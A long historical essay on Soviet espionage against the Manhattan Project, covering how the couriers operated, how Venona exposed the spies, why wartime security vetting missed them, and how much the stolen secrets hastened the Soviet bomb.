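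Moscow could therefore have known about the test several weeks before it happened. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new, extremely destructive bomb. Stalin said only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, concluded at the time that Stalin had not grasped its importance.

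On 19 September Fuchs met Gold again, near a large church on the outskirts of Santa Fe, and gave him another package. British troops had reached Kiel before the Russians, and Fuchs, who had led a Communist student group there, feared they would find the Gestapo's file on him. He also said that the Americans had closed several departments to him and that he would probably soon have to go home. Gold got back to New York on 22 September, just too late for his appointment with Yakovlev, and kept the package for about ten days before he could deliver it in Flushing.

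### How the couriers worked

The KGB used Gold so that its officers never had to meet Fuchs. Officers at the consulate might be under surveillance, but nobody had any reason to watch a chemist from Philadelphia. Gold knew enough science to talk to the physicists, and he said he paid for his travel himself. In case anyone asked how they knew each other, he and Fuchs agreed to say they had sat next to each other at a New York Philharmonic concert at Carnegie Hall. Gold was to copy the programme from a newspaper so that both could describe it.

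Spies and contacts who had never met identified each other by props and set phrases. Before Fuchs left England, the GRU arranged for him to carry a book and a tennis ball to his first meeting in New York, while his contact held a spare glove. The KGB thought this ridiculous because it would attract attention, but the meeting went ahead without trouble. For his return to London, Fuchs was to stand at an Underground station on the first Saturday evening of the month with five books tied with string, and his contact would carry a joke book by Bennett Cerf.

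Gold's emergency signal failed. If Yakovlev wanted to reach him through a new officer, Gold would receive two tickets in the post, and the date on them would determine when he should go to a particular bar in Queens. The tickets came late in 1946, too late to use, because the sender had written 6328 Kindred Street instead of 6823, so Yakovlev had to telephone Gold at work.

American surveillance stopped at least one meeting, according to Gold's testimony, which is the only evidence for it. Gold said that early in 1946 Yakovlev told him, as a lesson in caution, about a very important source who had come to New York at the end of 1945. Yakovlev did not name the source, but said intelligence men had followed this person so closely for days that he gave up on the meeting.

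Gold's wartime network ended that December. He mentioned to Yakovlev that he was working for Abraham Brothman, although Yakovlev had told him the authorities suspected Brothman of spying. "You spoiled eleven years of work," Yakovlev said, and told Gold they would not meet again in the United States. Yakovlev left the country that month, according to *The Atom Spy Case*.

### What Venona could prove

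This came out only because Soviet clerks broke their own rules. They turned each cable into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad. If a page is used only once, the result is unbreakable, but some pages were issued twice. When a codebreaker subtracts one message from another that used the same page, the random digits cancel, leaving the difference between the two coded texts. The codebreaker can then try likely words against that difference until both messages begin to make sense.

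The Army began trying to break Soviet codes in 1943 because Carter Clarke, an intelligence officer, feared that Stalin would make a separate peace with Hitler. Meredith Gardner, a cryptologist, first read part of a message in December 1946. In 1948 he asked Robert Lamphere, an FBI agent and later the Bureau's liaison with the codebreakers, for copies of Soviet commercial cables from 1944, which led to a major advance.

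The cables used cover names, so investigators had to work out from what the messages reported that "Rest" was Fuchs. The codebreakers found a report he had written on the bomb project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Few senior scientists had worked first on the Columbia process and then at Los Alamos, and by August 1949 the FBI and British intelligence had settled on Fuchs. His name had been in a notebook among a Canadian spy ring's papers for about four years, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, but nobody had made the connection.

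The governments wanted to keep Venona secret, so they needed other evidence to use in court. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after an officer of MI5, the British security service, had questioned him several times. His conviction rested on the confession alone. He was sentenced to fourteen years in prison, served nine, and moved to East Germany, where he died in 1988.

Fuchs did not know his American courier's name. He could describe a man who knew some chemistry, which Lamphere thought fitted about two million Americans. The courier, Gold, was already on file from an industrial espionage case. On 22 May 1950 Fuchs picked out Gold's photograph in London. Gold confessed in Philadelphia the same day, after agents searching his home found a map of Santa Fe. His description of the soldier in Albuquerque led to Greenglass, who confessed in June and named Rosenberg.

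Haynes blames the KGB for this chain of arrests. It broke the rule that a courier should not know two sources at the same site, because it had nobody else to send. He believes there would otherwise have been no Rosenberg case. The codebreakers already had 1944 messages about Rosenberg and Greenglass, though, so the FBI might have suspected them anyway. Hall's case suggests that it would then have lacked the evidence to arrest them. A cable gave Hall's name in plain letters, but he had never met Gold. In August 1950 AFSA reported that he could not yet be arrested, because nothing outside the cables showed what he had done. When the FBI questioned him, he did not confess. He later moved to Britain, and the public learned of his spying when the government released the Venona messages in 1995.

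Some of the trial evidence is weaker than the cables. Greenglass testified in 1951 that his sister Ethel, Rosenberg's wife, had typed up the notes on the bomb. A year earlier he had told a grand jury that he never spoke to her about it, and in old age he said he thought Ruth had typed them. A Soviet cable of November 1944 reported that Ethel knew about her husband's work but took no part in it, because of ill health. The United States executed both Rosenbergs in June 1953. Gold's story also changed between the grand jury and the trial, according to History News Network's *Rosenberg Witness Harry Gold Gave Varying Accounts*, so details that rest on him alone, such as what Yakovlev said, are less certain. Fuchs's confession and the cables confirm the main outline.

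### Koval and Seborer

The codebreakers opened the same 1950 memo by stating that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic ring. But the FBI had missed Hall, as well as two soldiers who had no connection with Gold.

Koval was a trained agent. He was from Sioux City, Iowa, but his Communist parents took the family to the Soviet Union in 1932. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, joined the GRU and returned to the United States around the end of the 1930s under his own name. The Army drafted him and, unaware of his time in Moscow, sent him for technical training. In August 1944 he started work in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, a job that presumably took him to every area where radiation had to be measured.

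According to the museum, he reported on the Oak Ridge plants to a Soviet contact known as "Faraday". In June 1945 he moved to Dayton, where the project was making polonium for the initiator, a small device that releases neutrons at the centre of the implosion bomb to start the chain reaction. He left the country in 1948 and died in Moscow in 2006. The next year Vladimir Putin named him a Hero of the Russian Federation and credited him with helping the Soviet bomb programme.

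The award is good evidence that Koval was a spy but weaker evidence of what he achieved, since governments have reasons to make heroes of their agents. Haynes cautions that very little has leaked from the GRU's archives, and that historians can't be sure how much of Koval's story is reliable.

Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified Oscar Seborer as the fourth spy at Los Alamos. He came from a family of Communists and their sympathisers in New York and had studied electrical engineering. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a friend of his eldest brother and a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 Needleman told Jack Childs, a trusted comrade who was in fact an FBI informant, that Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". The FBI had also bugged Needleman's office, and its recording confirms another conversation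 in which he said that Oscar had been in New Mexico.

A second piece of evidence is in Vassiliev's notes, which show that in 1947 Moscow asked its officers to re-contact a group that included three brothers. One of them, "Godsend", had supplied information from Los Alamos, and Moscow wondered whether he could return there. Seborer applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos that May and withdrew a month later. The match is convincing, but it depends on combining the two sources, because neither gives both his real name and his cover name.

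It is much less clear what he gave away. The 1947 message also said the group had "hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest he may have passed more to the GRU earlier, perhaps from Oak Ridge, where he was stationed before Los Alamos. He could have been the source of the notes on K-25 that the FBI found in Arthur Adams's hotel room, but so could Koval. The Soviet government gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964, a fairly common decoration.

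Seborer sailed for Europe in July 1951 with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother, and by the following year they had slipped into the Soviet bloc. The FBI learned he was a spy only after he was out of reach, and even then it questioned few people for fear of exposing Childs. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) reports that Los Alamos now counts him with Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. "Perseus", earlier thought to be another spy, was a fiction that Russian intelligence officers spread to protect Hall while he was alive.

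### Alan Nunn May and the question of Hanford

May, a British physicist and secret Communist, joined the Anglo-Canadian team in Montreal in January 1943. Soviet officers at the embassy in Ottawa knew of his politics and his work before they approached him. In 1945 he gave one of them a written report on what he knew about atomic energy, along with samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, probably from the Chicago laboratory, which he had visited three times. He accepted $500, but he may also have thought he was helping an ally.

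May was exposed through a defector, not through Venona. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the embassy, defected with papers that revealed the Canadian spy ring. British investigators questioned May early in 1946 and arrested him after he confessed. He received a ten-year sentence but would not name his Soviet contact. He maintained that most of what he passed on was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee did not believe him, because he had known far more than the governments ever published, and it recommended assuming that he had told the Russians everything important. That was a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence of what his report contained.

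May matters for Hanford because he knew how engineers had solved some of the problems in building its reactors. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who worked in Canada and took part in secret discussions at Chicago, knew this too. He disappeared behind the Iron Curtain with his family in 1950. The Committee ranked him second only to Fuchs, but mainly for what he could have told the Russians after he arrived. It had no proof that he spied during the war.

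No known Soviet source worked at Hanford. The letter from Adams that reached Moscow in June 1944 did not mention a plant in Washington State, so the GRU probably had nobody there then. The Soviets could still have had a source there, because most GRU records are closed and some cover names in the Venona messages remain unidentified. Hanford's secrets may also have leaked through Chicago or Montreal, where scientists knew how the reactors worked.

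### Why two reports were better than one

Every serious ranking of the atomic spies puts Fuchs first. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, notes that Fuchs knew about both weapon design and uranium production, and that as a member of the scientific staff he could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions. Oppenheimer's policy of open discussion therefore gave him knowledge of every major part of the work at Los Alamos. He was also one of the few people who thoroughly understood the physics of implosion.

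Carr, the laboratory's historian, rates Seborer's information about level with Greenglass's, which seems fair as a judgement of what each man could have known. He wrote partly to answer a *New York Times* article that said Seborer knew more than the other three. Seborer worked in the group responsible for the circuit that fired all the detonators at once, and he helped measure the Trinity test. He would have known a few electronic components very well, but probably little about the explosives and nothing about making plutonium.

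Greenglass's value is harder to judge. When Gold offered to visit him again in September 1945, Yakovlev refused. The Joint Committee took this as a sign that the Russians had lost interest, but Gold testified that Yakovlev refused because the visit might endanger the meeting with Fuchs. Yakovlev may have realised by then that sending one courier to both men had been a mistake. The Committee's other evidence is stronger. A Soviet official had asked Greenglass for the mathematical formula for the lenses, and he could not provide it.

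Hall was a junior scientist, and Fuchs knew some of the same things better. But Hall had reported on implosion in the autumn of 1944, while the KGB was still looking for Fuchs. When Fuchs reappeared early in 1945, Moscow could compare their reports. As Haynes explains, an intelligence service with a single source can't tell whether he is accurate, exaggerating or being used by the other side to pass on false information. A false design would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, which had no reactor to make plutonium and so couldn't test the idea. Two men who did not know about each other were unlikely to invent the same false design. Greenglass added a third account, from the workshop.

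Fuchs and Hall worked at the same laboratory, so if its scientists had been wrong about implosion, both reports would have contained the same mistake. The matching reports showed that the two men were honest, but proving that the design worked required a test. That came with the Trinity explosion in July 1945, about six weeks after Fuchs handed over the plans.

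## Why did the security system miss these spies?

Each of these spies had a job on the project and had passed whatever check the Army, an employer or an allied government made, so none of them had to break in. They handed over what they learned at work, usually in cities where the Army's guards had no authority. Officials and historians have blamed the failure on many things, from British carelessness to rivalry between the Army and the FBI, but some of these explanations fit some spies much better than others.

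### How each spy got a clearance

The Army itself brought in three of the seven spies, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval, who were draftees it assigned by their skills. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Koval scored very high on the Army's technical tests. Koval left his Moscow engineering degree off his forms and lied about his years abroad.

Employers chose Hall and McNutt. Hall's Harvard professors recommended him as a physicist, and Kellex hired McNutt because it needed engineers. Fuchs and May came with written assurances from the British government.

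Nothing suggests that these men had the criminal records or Axis links that the ordinary check looked for, but most had a political history. Greenglass had been in the Young Communist League, and his brother-in-law, Rosenberg, had lost a job at an electronics firm for being a Communist. McNutt's father had helped to found the Communist Party of Kansas. Hall was a Communist who had been a labour organiser at college, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Seborer came from a Communist family, and Koval had lived in the Soviet Union.

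A search of police files for the man's own name would have missed most of this. An investigator would have had to ask about relatives, friends and student politics, and the District had no time to do that for everyone.

May would have been harder to catch, because he had kept his communism secret. The one outward sign was that he belonged to the Canadian Association of Scientific Workers, which had a Communist president. He presumably joined after he arrived in Montreal, when he already had his clearance.

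### Britain's check on Fuchs

Soon after Fuchs reached Britain in 1933, the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, reported that he was a Communist. The report was true, but British officials could not check it in Germany and did not trust the source. In 1940 they interned him with other Germans and shipped him to Canada. A tribunal examined his case and released him.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working on the bomb at Birmingham, wanted to hire Klaus Fuchs. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* quotes Peierls's own account, in which he wrote to Fuchs before he had permission to offer him the work. Officials first instructed Peierls "to tell him as little as possible", but then gave Fuchs a full clearance, and he started in May 1941. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article, the clearance covered Tube Alloys, as Britain's atomic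 project was code-named. When MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham about Fuchs, he replied that Fuchs had not come to notice and that Peierls had vouched for him, so one of the main references came from the man who wanted to employ him.

British accounts disagree about how much officials knew about Fuchs's Communism. Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, told the House of Commons in March 1950 that the Gestapo accused everybody of being a Communist, and that an inquiry had found no support for the charge against Fuchs. Sir Hartley Shawcross, who prosecuted Fuchs, said that the wartime investigations had found no link between him and British members of the Communist Party. This left out a good deal, because Fuchs had joined the party in Germany and the acquaintance who introduced him to Soviet intelligence was a foreigner. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also reprinted an account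 by the writer Rebecca West, who said the tribunal had accepted his party membership as proof that he was against the Nazis. If she was right, officials looking for Nazis had counted the most important warning about Fuchs in his favour. However, West cited no evidence in that passage, and Attlee had the security services' reputation to defend.

The Manhattan District then accepted Fuchs's British clearance without checking it. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to work together on atomic energy but left the method of clearing people to the agencies involved. The District received written assurances from Britain that Fuchs and May were loyal. It did not ask what evidence supported them, because Britain was a sovereign country. Fuchs was a German scientist newly arrived from abroad, and the District normally investigated such people further, but the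 British assurance exempted him.

### Jobs that required the secrets

Compartmentalization did little to stop Fuchs because his work required the secrets. Karl Cohen, who had directed theoretical work in the Columbia group, told the Joint Committee in 1951 that the District issued the British a pass for each visit, naming the people they could see, the subjects they could discuss and the dates. Fuchs kept to the rules. On 22 December 1943 he attended a meeting at Kellex, chaired by Groves, that reviewed K-25's pumps, valves, controls and barriers. He then agreed to calculate how variations in the gas flow would affect the plant's output, and Kellex gave him the complete process design for this work.

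Cohen thought Fuchs could have worked out the diffusion plant's design from much less information. The quantities in such a plant depend on one another, so a theorist who knows a few of them can calculate the rest within narrow limits. Groves had feared that foreign intelligence services would piece information together, and Fuchs could do this by himself. Britain had not compartmentalized its own physicists' work either. Cohen believed that by the end of 1943 Fuchs knew as much about the whole project as its most senior Americans. But Manson Benedict, who ran process development at Kellex, remembered that Fuchs's contact with the work ended before the plant started up, and that he may not have known which barrier the engineers finally used.

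At Los Alamos, Fuchs did not need such passes. Oppenheimer later wrote that the British team there had "complete access to all information and all reports", even in areas where it did no work. Members of the open colloquium learned still more there.

Compartmentalization protected the project from most of its workforce. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the three countries' atomic work and that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. But the project needed those few hundred people, and Soviet intelligence concentrated on them.

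### Spying from conviction

An investigator looking for unexplained money would have found little. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their sources to make them easier to blackmail. Fuchs took some money and told his courier he had done so to prove his loyalty. He had heard that the KGB used payment to bind its agents morally. Greenglass seems to have wanted the money, but what he got during the war would hardly have changed how he lived.

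The spies' behaviour gave little away. Fuchs was known for obeying the security rules scrupulously, and he was careful about what he said in front of people without a clearance. He avoided talking about politics, but not so strictly that anyone noticed. "If he was a spy, he played his role absolutely perfectly," said Hans Bethe, who headed the Theoretical Division. Fuchs wrote in his confession that he had kept his thoughts in "two separate compartments" so that he could be at ease with his friends.

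Spies who act from conviction usually have a political past. In the 1930s the KGB avoided recruiting American Communists as sources because it expected the FBI to look at them first if it suspected anything, but by 1944 the KGB was using them regularly. The best way to find these spies was therefore to examine their political associations, which a brief file search would rarely have uncovered.

### Germany came first

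According to Haynes, the Soviet Union ranked fourth on the wartime list of espionage threats. Germany ranked first, followed by Japan and Italy, which were about equal. The ranking was reasonable, since the Allies were at war with those three countries and feared a German bomb.

The District had to hide even the existence of the project from Germany and Japan, so its agents had to guard against leaks from every employee. The Joint Committee thought this spread the effort too widely and left too little for the few people who could help the Soviet Union most. The District's own totals, quoted by FAS, support this view, since it investigated about fifteen leaks for every suspected case of espionage. The totals are also consistent with what Groves told Congress after the war, though he was defending himself, that the security system had been designed mainly to stop leaks and indiscretions and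 not to find disloyal people.

The Army did act against Soviet spying when it detected it, as at Berkeley. Through a microphone in the house of Steve Nelson, the Communist Party's chief organiser in the San Francisco area, the FBI overheard Weinberg offer information. Investigators were watching Kamen when he had lunch with a Soviet diplomat. In both cases, contact with a Soviet or Communist exposed the employee.

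That method worked much less well at Los Alamos. The nearest Soviet consulate was hundreds of miles away, and the couriers, Gold and Sax, were Americans nobody was following. Hall did risk detection when he went to the Communist Party's office in New York. Agents watching the office might have noticed him, but only if they knew he was a young physicist on leave from a secret laboratory.

Oppenheimer's warning in August 1943 about a go-between at Berkeley was another chance to widen the search. The National Counterintelligence Center's account describes no wider review of Los Alamos in response. A single review that autumn would probably have caught none of the main spies, because Hall, Greenglass and Fuchs arrived later. The Army would have had to start asking every newcomer about Communist friends and relatives, and even then the British assurance would have exempted Fuchs.

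### The Army and the FBI

In April 1943, General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, agreed with an FBI official that the Bureau would not investigate anyone connected with the atomic project unless military intelligence specifically asked. The agreement lasted as long as the Manhattan District did, according to the FBI's file on Fuchs. Haynes says the Bureau took a couple of years to find out that the project existed. That seems too long, because within ten months of the District's creation the Bureau had already agreed to stay out.

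The Army and the FBI sometimes watched the same person without knowing it. Haynes writes that teams from both were following Kamen when he met the Soviet diplomat. They tried to enter the restaurant at the same moment, recognised each other and sat on opposite sides of the room. Kamen lost his job despite the clumsy surveillance.

The division between the FBI and the District mattered more with Fuchs. The FBI asked the District who was in the British mission, and on 28 March 1944 the District sent a list that included his name. On 11 August the District told the FBI that he was moving to Los Alamos. The District never asked for an investigation, so the FBI had the name of the most important atomic spy for the rest of the war but did not act on it.

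An FBI check in 1944 might still have found nothing. The Bureau later connected three leads to Fuchs. Police did not have the first, a notebook from the Canadian spy case, until after the war. The second, a list of Communists in a captured German document, was probably not yet in Allied hands. The third was his sister's husband in Massachusetts, who had been a party member. An investigator who found the brother-in-law would have had a reason to ask London for its file on Fuchs and might then have learned of the Gestapo report.

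Officials had a much better chance to catch Fuchs after the war. In October 1947 Britain asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the District, to clear him for a visit. The Commission did so on 7 November without sending his name to the FBI. Instead, it accepted British clearances, as Britain accepted American ones. By then the FBI was responsible for checking the Commission's staff, and the Canadian notebook had been in official hands for more than a year. During the visit, a guard escorted Fuchs from the gate of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, and the Commission allowed him to see only two unclassified instruments.

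The FBI wrote this account after Fuchs's arrest, when it had a strong motive to blame others. But the dates are precise, and Groves also said he had relied on the British government's word. A check in 1947 would have come too late to protect the wartime bomb, though it might have ended his spying in England sooner.

### Keeping the project away from Congress

The District also aimed to keep the project secret from Congress, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet spies. Groves feared that the project would lose its funding and that Congress would investigate its leaders after the war.

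It is hard to name a spy who got in because the Army was busy keeping Congress quiet. That work mostly took the time of a few senior men, and the agents who followed suspects were not involved. The link may be indirect, since an Army that wanted as few outsiders as possible to know about the project also had a reason to keep the FBI out and to avoid putting suspects on trial.

Groves also spent little time on security. He estimated at a 1954 hearing that security work took up about 5 per cent of his time during his Army career (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

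### Which measure could have stopped whom?

The table gives a judgement, in hindsight, of whether each measure could have stopped each spy if the District or its allies had used it well.

| | Fence | Compartmentalization | Censorship | Background check | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | No, he had a pass | No, his work needed the secrets | No, he met couriers in person | Yes, if it had pursued the Gestapo report | Yes, on his trips to Santa Fe |
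| Hall | No, he had a pass | Partly, with stricter rules at Los Alamos | No, he used a friend as courier | Probably, through his student politics | Possibly, in New York |
| Greenglass | No, he had a pass | Partly, it limited what he understood | No, his wife carried the offer | Yes, through Rosenberg | Possibly, by watching Rosenberg |
| Seborer | No, he had a pass | Partly, he knew mainly electronics | Unlikely | Probably, through his family | Unknown |
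| Koval | No, he had a pass | Partly, but his job took him around the plants | Unlikely | Yes, if it had verified his missing years | Unknown |
| May | No, he was an authorised visitor | Partly, he knew mainly reactors | No, he met an officer in person | Unlikely, his politics were secret | Yes, by watching the Soviet embassy |
| McNutt | No, he worked in an office | Partly, he designed only some of the plant | Unlikely | Yes, through his father | Possibly, by watching Rosenberg |

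The fence could not have stopped any of these spies, and censorship probably could not have either. Both could still slow a spy down, as the KGB found when it lost touch with Fuchs. Compartmentalization reduced what the less senior men could give away. Background checks were the only measure that might have kept most of them out, which is why the Joint Committee concluded that "personnel security is primary."

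Surveillance could have worked against Fuchs, because he had to leave Los Alamos to meet Gold. The Army gave some scientists bodyguards, but not Fuchs. A guard in the car on 2 June 1945 would have prevented the meeting in Santa Fe, or at least forced Fuchs to explain it.

### What a stricter check would have cost

When spies are rare, checking everyone can flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose the District had checked 400,000 people, including the six spies in the table who worked in the United States, and that the check flagged half of the spies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. These error rates are invented for illustration, and the real check was probably worse at finding Communists.

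- It would flag 3 of the 6 spies.
- It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 399,994 people, or about 4,000.
- Only about one in 1,300 of the people flagged would be a spy.

Someone would then have to find the three spies among the 4,003 people flagged. If one agent spent two six-day weeks on each person, the whole CIC Detachment of 309 would need about half a year and could do no other work. The other three spies would have passed the check and would attract no further attention. If the District dismissed everyone the check flagged, it would remove three spies but lose 4,000 other workers during a severe labour shortage.

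Checking a smaller group would produce far fewer false alarms for each spy caught. If two spies, Fuchs and Hall, were among the 500 people who knew the most important secrets, the same check would flag one of them and about five innocent people. A few agents could investigate all six thoroughly.

But 1 per cent is probably too low for these people, because many scientists of the time had Communist friends or had given money to left-wing causes. If the check wrongly flagged 10 per cent, it would pick out about 50 innocent scientists along with the one spy. Ten agents could still investigate all of them in about ten weeks. Dismissing 50 of the 500 would have been far more damaging, because physicists were much harder to replace than construction workers.

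### Was the failure avoidable?

Attlee said that Britain could have found Fuchs out only with the kind of secret police that totalitarian countries had. When the Joint Committee's report criticised British security in 1951, he told the Commons that he did "not necessarily accept all the statements" in it (Hansard, 1951). Yet in 1950 his own government had introduced positive vetting for atomic work, under which investigators actively looked into a person's background instead of waiting for something bad to turn up. This went well beyond asking a chief constable and a professor, and it did not need a secret police.

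Information available to officials also supports the view that the spies were avoidable. Fuchs's British file contained a Gestapo accusation, and Hall had been politically active at Harvard shortly before he joined the project. Interviews with people who knew them could have raised doubts about both, and stricter vetting would probably have excluded them.

A rule strict enough to exclude the spies would also have excluded people the project needed to build the bomb. Many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so the project had to accept less certainty about loyalty to get the ablest people. For example, Groves testified that the security officers reported that they "could not and would not clear" Oppenheimer. The British might also have resented American investigators going through their files. According to the Joint Committee, almost all qualified American scientists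 believed that the project could not have built the bomb in time without its British and Canadian colleagues.

This argument is strong for Oppenheimer and for the British team as a whole, but weaker for the individual spies. Bethe called Fuchs "one of the most valuable men in my division", but Benedict wrote that none of the British group's studies for K-25 had been vital to the plant. Losing Fuchs would have hurt Los Alamos, but it had other theorists. The District could have replaced Hall, a teenager in a junior post; Greenglass, a machinist; and Koval and Seborer, soldiers with technical training.

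Groves's policy of weighing usefulness against risk did not require him to clear these spies. A young machinist with a Communist brother-in-law would have been easy to turn away, but nobody weighed the risk because nobody had looked for it. The District could have avoided much of the failure by thoroughly investigating everyone with access to the bomb's design and keeping brief checks for the rest. Fuchs would have been harder to screen out, because the District would also have had to insist on seeing the evidence behind an ally's assurance. But excluding Hall alone would have left Moscow without a second physicist's report to check against Fuchs's.

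A closer check would still have caused some injustice. After the war the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. During the war, a physicist with a few left-wing friends could easily have lost his job over similarly unproven allegations.

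## How much did the stolen secrets speed up the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sooner than most American experts had expected. Estimates of how much time its spies saved range from about one year to ten, and the lower figures fit the evidence better. By the summer of 1945 Moscow had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but it had no plutonium, no reactor to make it in and very little uranium.

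### From the British report to the test

Soviet physicists were studying fission before any spy reported on it. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, close to the 25 pounds (11 kilograms) British scientists estimated that summer. Their calculation built on a paper that Peierls, who hired Fuchs soon afterwards, had published openly in 1940. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped their work. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives this account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

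The British report reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it. The German army was closing in on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The following April a physicist named Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics to keep it from Germany. Flerov noticed this and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, as Peierls recounts in his 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books.

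| Date | Step in the Soviet programme |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | The British report reaches Moscow |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders a study of whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| Early 1943 | A decree puts the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge |
| June 1945 | Fuchs hands over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin turns the project into a crash programme |
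| 1946 | The Soviet Union finds large uranium deposits in its zone of Germany |
| 25 December 1946 | An experimental reactor starts up |
| June 1948 | A reactor for producing plutonium starts up |
| 29 August 1949 | The first bomb explodes |
| 1951 | Soviet plants produce their first highly enriched uranium |

The wartime Soviet project was small. Holloway estimates it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by then but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

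Kurchatov's first schedule called for bombs in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the scientists would miss the date. The first Soviet bomb came about two years behind that schedule, though it still seemed alarmingly early to officials in Washington.

### What the intelligence changed

Stolen reports helped to start the Soviet project. Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret reports on British and American work with changing their minds. News of German research also reached Stalin. When Kurchatov first read the British report in late 1942, he judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. The early start gave him a team and time to design a reactor. He began the design in 1943 but had too little uranium to build the reactor.

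The most valuable technical information concerned plutonium. Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, a process called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of metal into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did with uranium. With plutonium, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces fully came together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small explosion. Implosion brings the metal together fast enough to avoid this.

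Flerov and a colleague had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, but nobody in the Soviet Union had any plutonium to test. Kurchatov learned from Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos that spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium would set off a gun-type bomb too early, and that implosion solved the problem. He learned this years before he could have discovered the problem using plutonium from his own reactors.

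The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, though probably not an exact one. Khariton, who directed the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly. With enough enriched uranium, they would have built the simpler gun-type bomb first.

Soviet scientists still had to do the laboratory work themselves. Even with two matching reports from Los Alamos, Khariton's team checked everything because it could not be sure that Fuchs's description was completely reliable. Mistakes were dangerous for the scientists personally. According to a story that went round among them, Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then used the same list to hand out medals when it succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

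Kurchatov could also use the stolen data to guide and check his colleagues' research. He could not tell most of them that the data existed, so he suggested promising directions in meetings and seminars and let them do the work themselves, which earned him a reputation for brilliant intuition. Some scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. They learned the truth only around the end of the Soviet Union, and some found it painful. The secrecy protected the spies, but Soviet physicists spent time rediscovering results that Kurchatov already had.

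### What Moscow could learn without spies

The United States published much of the general story itself. Within a week of Hiroshima, the Army released the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, which Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes as part history and part elementary physics text. Groves supported publication partly because the report defined what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

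A Soviet engineer could learn from the report that reactors made plutonium on an industrial scale, that several methods of enriching uranium had worked, and roughly how large an effort each had taken. This helped the Soviets decide which factories to build, but the report did not describe implosion. Spies supplied the bomb's design and the measurements behind it. Peierls thought both kinds of information helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible methods.

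Using the bomb inevitably revealed that it worked. Before the Trinity test, Soviet agents had reported that the Americans expected a yield of 5 kilotons, equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The bombing of Hiroshima was more destructive than Moscow had anticipated, and it gave Stalin a reason to spend whatever a bomb would cost, which four years of intelligence reports had not done.

### Uranium, reactors and factories

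In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not yield much. The United States already had rich ore from the Belgian Congo, and Groves was trying to keep the rest of the world's supply under Western control. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy. Groves also had a plant near Berlin bombed because it had made uranium metal.

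The Americans missed some of the German ore. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, tracked down a secret store of about 100 tons of uranium oxide at Neustadt. Kurchatov said the oxide saved a year on the experimental reactor. Lower estimates of the time saved by all the spies together are also a year, although saving a year on the first reactor may not have saved a year on the bomb.

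Larger supplies came from the mountains on the border of Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1951, the atomic programme had more than 600,000 people, according to official Soviet figures. Roughly half of them worked on uranium supply, with about 200,000 mining in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 prospecting or mining at home. Many historians therefore see uranium as a tighter constraint than knowledge, at least in the first years. Groves's attempt to corner the ore eventually failed because prospectors found uranium in many kinds of rock once governments wanted it.

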